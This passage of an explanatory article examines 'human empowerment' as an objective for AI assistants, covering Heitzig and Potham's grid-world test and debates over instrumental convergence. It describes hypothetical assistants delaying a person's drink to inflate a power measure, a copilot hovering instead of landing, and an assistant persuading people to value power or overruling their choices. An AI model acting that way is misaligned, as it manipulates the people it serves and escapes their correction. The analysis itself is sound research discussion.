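Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid world with one simulated person behind a locked door. Any open cell could be the person's goal. The program first learned how the person would act for each goal, then trained the assistant to raise aggregate power, with $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = 1$, $\eta = 1.1$ and $\beta_r = 5$. In all five training runs, the assistant fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

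The result shows that an assistant can learn a sequence of helpful actions from this objective without knowing the person's goal. It gives little evidence on whether the objective is better than its rivals, because opening the door would also raise the person's channel capacity, and the experiment did not compare the two objectives. The experiment included only one person, so it could not test how the assistant distributes power. It also had no pause button and no opportunity to deceive anyone. Heitzig and Potham plan a companion paper on estimating the measures in larger worlds and testing the approach, and they call for experiments with real people.

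### Would more power serve almost any goal?

A broader argument for human empowerment doesn't depend on these formulas. It starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals share many intermediate ones. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to sail around the world both benefit from health, money and knowledge. AI safety researchers usually cite this as a reason to expect AI systems to seek power for themselves. Supporters of human empowerment draw the more hopeful conclusion that an AI system could serve people's long-term goals by giving them power, without learning what those goals are. They argue that the more weight people give to the distant future, the closer the best plan for their goals comes to the plan that maximises their power.

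This is most convincing for the early stages of a plan. If savings grow by 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $4,320 after 30 years, which helps with almost anything the person might want to buy. But they eventually have to spend the money to get what they want, and an assistant whose only objective was their power would still prefer them to save it. Critics also point to Du and colleagues' experiment, in which the copilot hovered instead of landing when empowerment was weighted too heavily.

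Supporters reply that the game is too short to test the argument, because a pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead would keep more options by landing safely. For the short term, supporters would combine empowerment with a learned model of what people want. That is a substantial concession, since the assistant must then learn people's wishes and someone must decide where the short term ends.

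Long-term aggregate power has the same problem. Suppose a faultless drinks machine serves one drink, after which the person has no further choices. The assistant can keep the machine locked for any length of time, but must announce the opening time in advance. "Still waiting" counts as a third goal. With $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = \eta = \rho = 1$ and both discount factors at 0.99, $L$ is highest if the person waits about 90 steps for their drink. The assistant would open the machine sooner if having the drink led to new choices, but the measure counts the drink itself only as one attained goal.

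Critics also worry that an assistant could make people want more power. It could make someone richer in the long run either by spending a day earning money for them or by spending the day persuading them to care more about money. Supporters answer that a highly capable AI system would find it easier to earn the money itself. It could still do both, and supporters accept that the system might eventually try to change people's minds if their minds became the main limit on their power. They expect such changes to be in people's long-term interest, but that assumes the convergence argument is correct.

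Heitzig and Potham's measure weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. Because the measure counts every possible goal equally, the assistant gains nothing merely from a person wanting power more. But the assistant could still raise $L$ by giving people habits that keep them in places with many options, such as choosing the town over the cabin.

Supporters and critics disagree more deeply about what people value for its own sake. Supporters argue that curiosity, the desire for status and even fun evolved because they tended to increase our ancestors' power, so an AI system that pursues power for people will preserve most of what they care about. Critics reply that this confuses the origin of a desire with its object. People may enjoy sweet food because sugar once helped their ancestors survive, but they want the taste. Two people with equal power could also use it to create very different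 futures, and the values behind those differences may be the ones least connected with power.

The two sides also disagree about people who deliberately give up options. A protester may chain themselves to a tree, or someone may spend most of their savings on a single trip. Supporters say many of these people are trading one kind of power for another, such as money for friendships and stories to tell. That explanation fails for a person who wants to die. Supporters think a well-designed AI system should prevent suicide, because most people would want it to. Critics answer that if people can make such a decision only by overruling the assistant, the objective isn't enough by itself, and people still need a way to correct the assistant.
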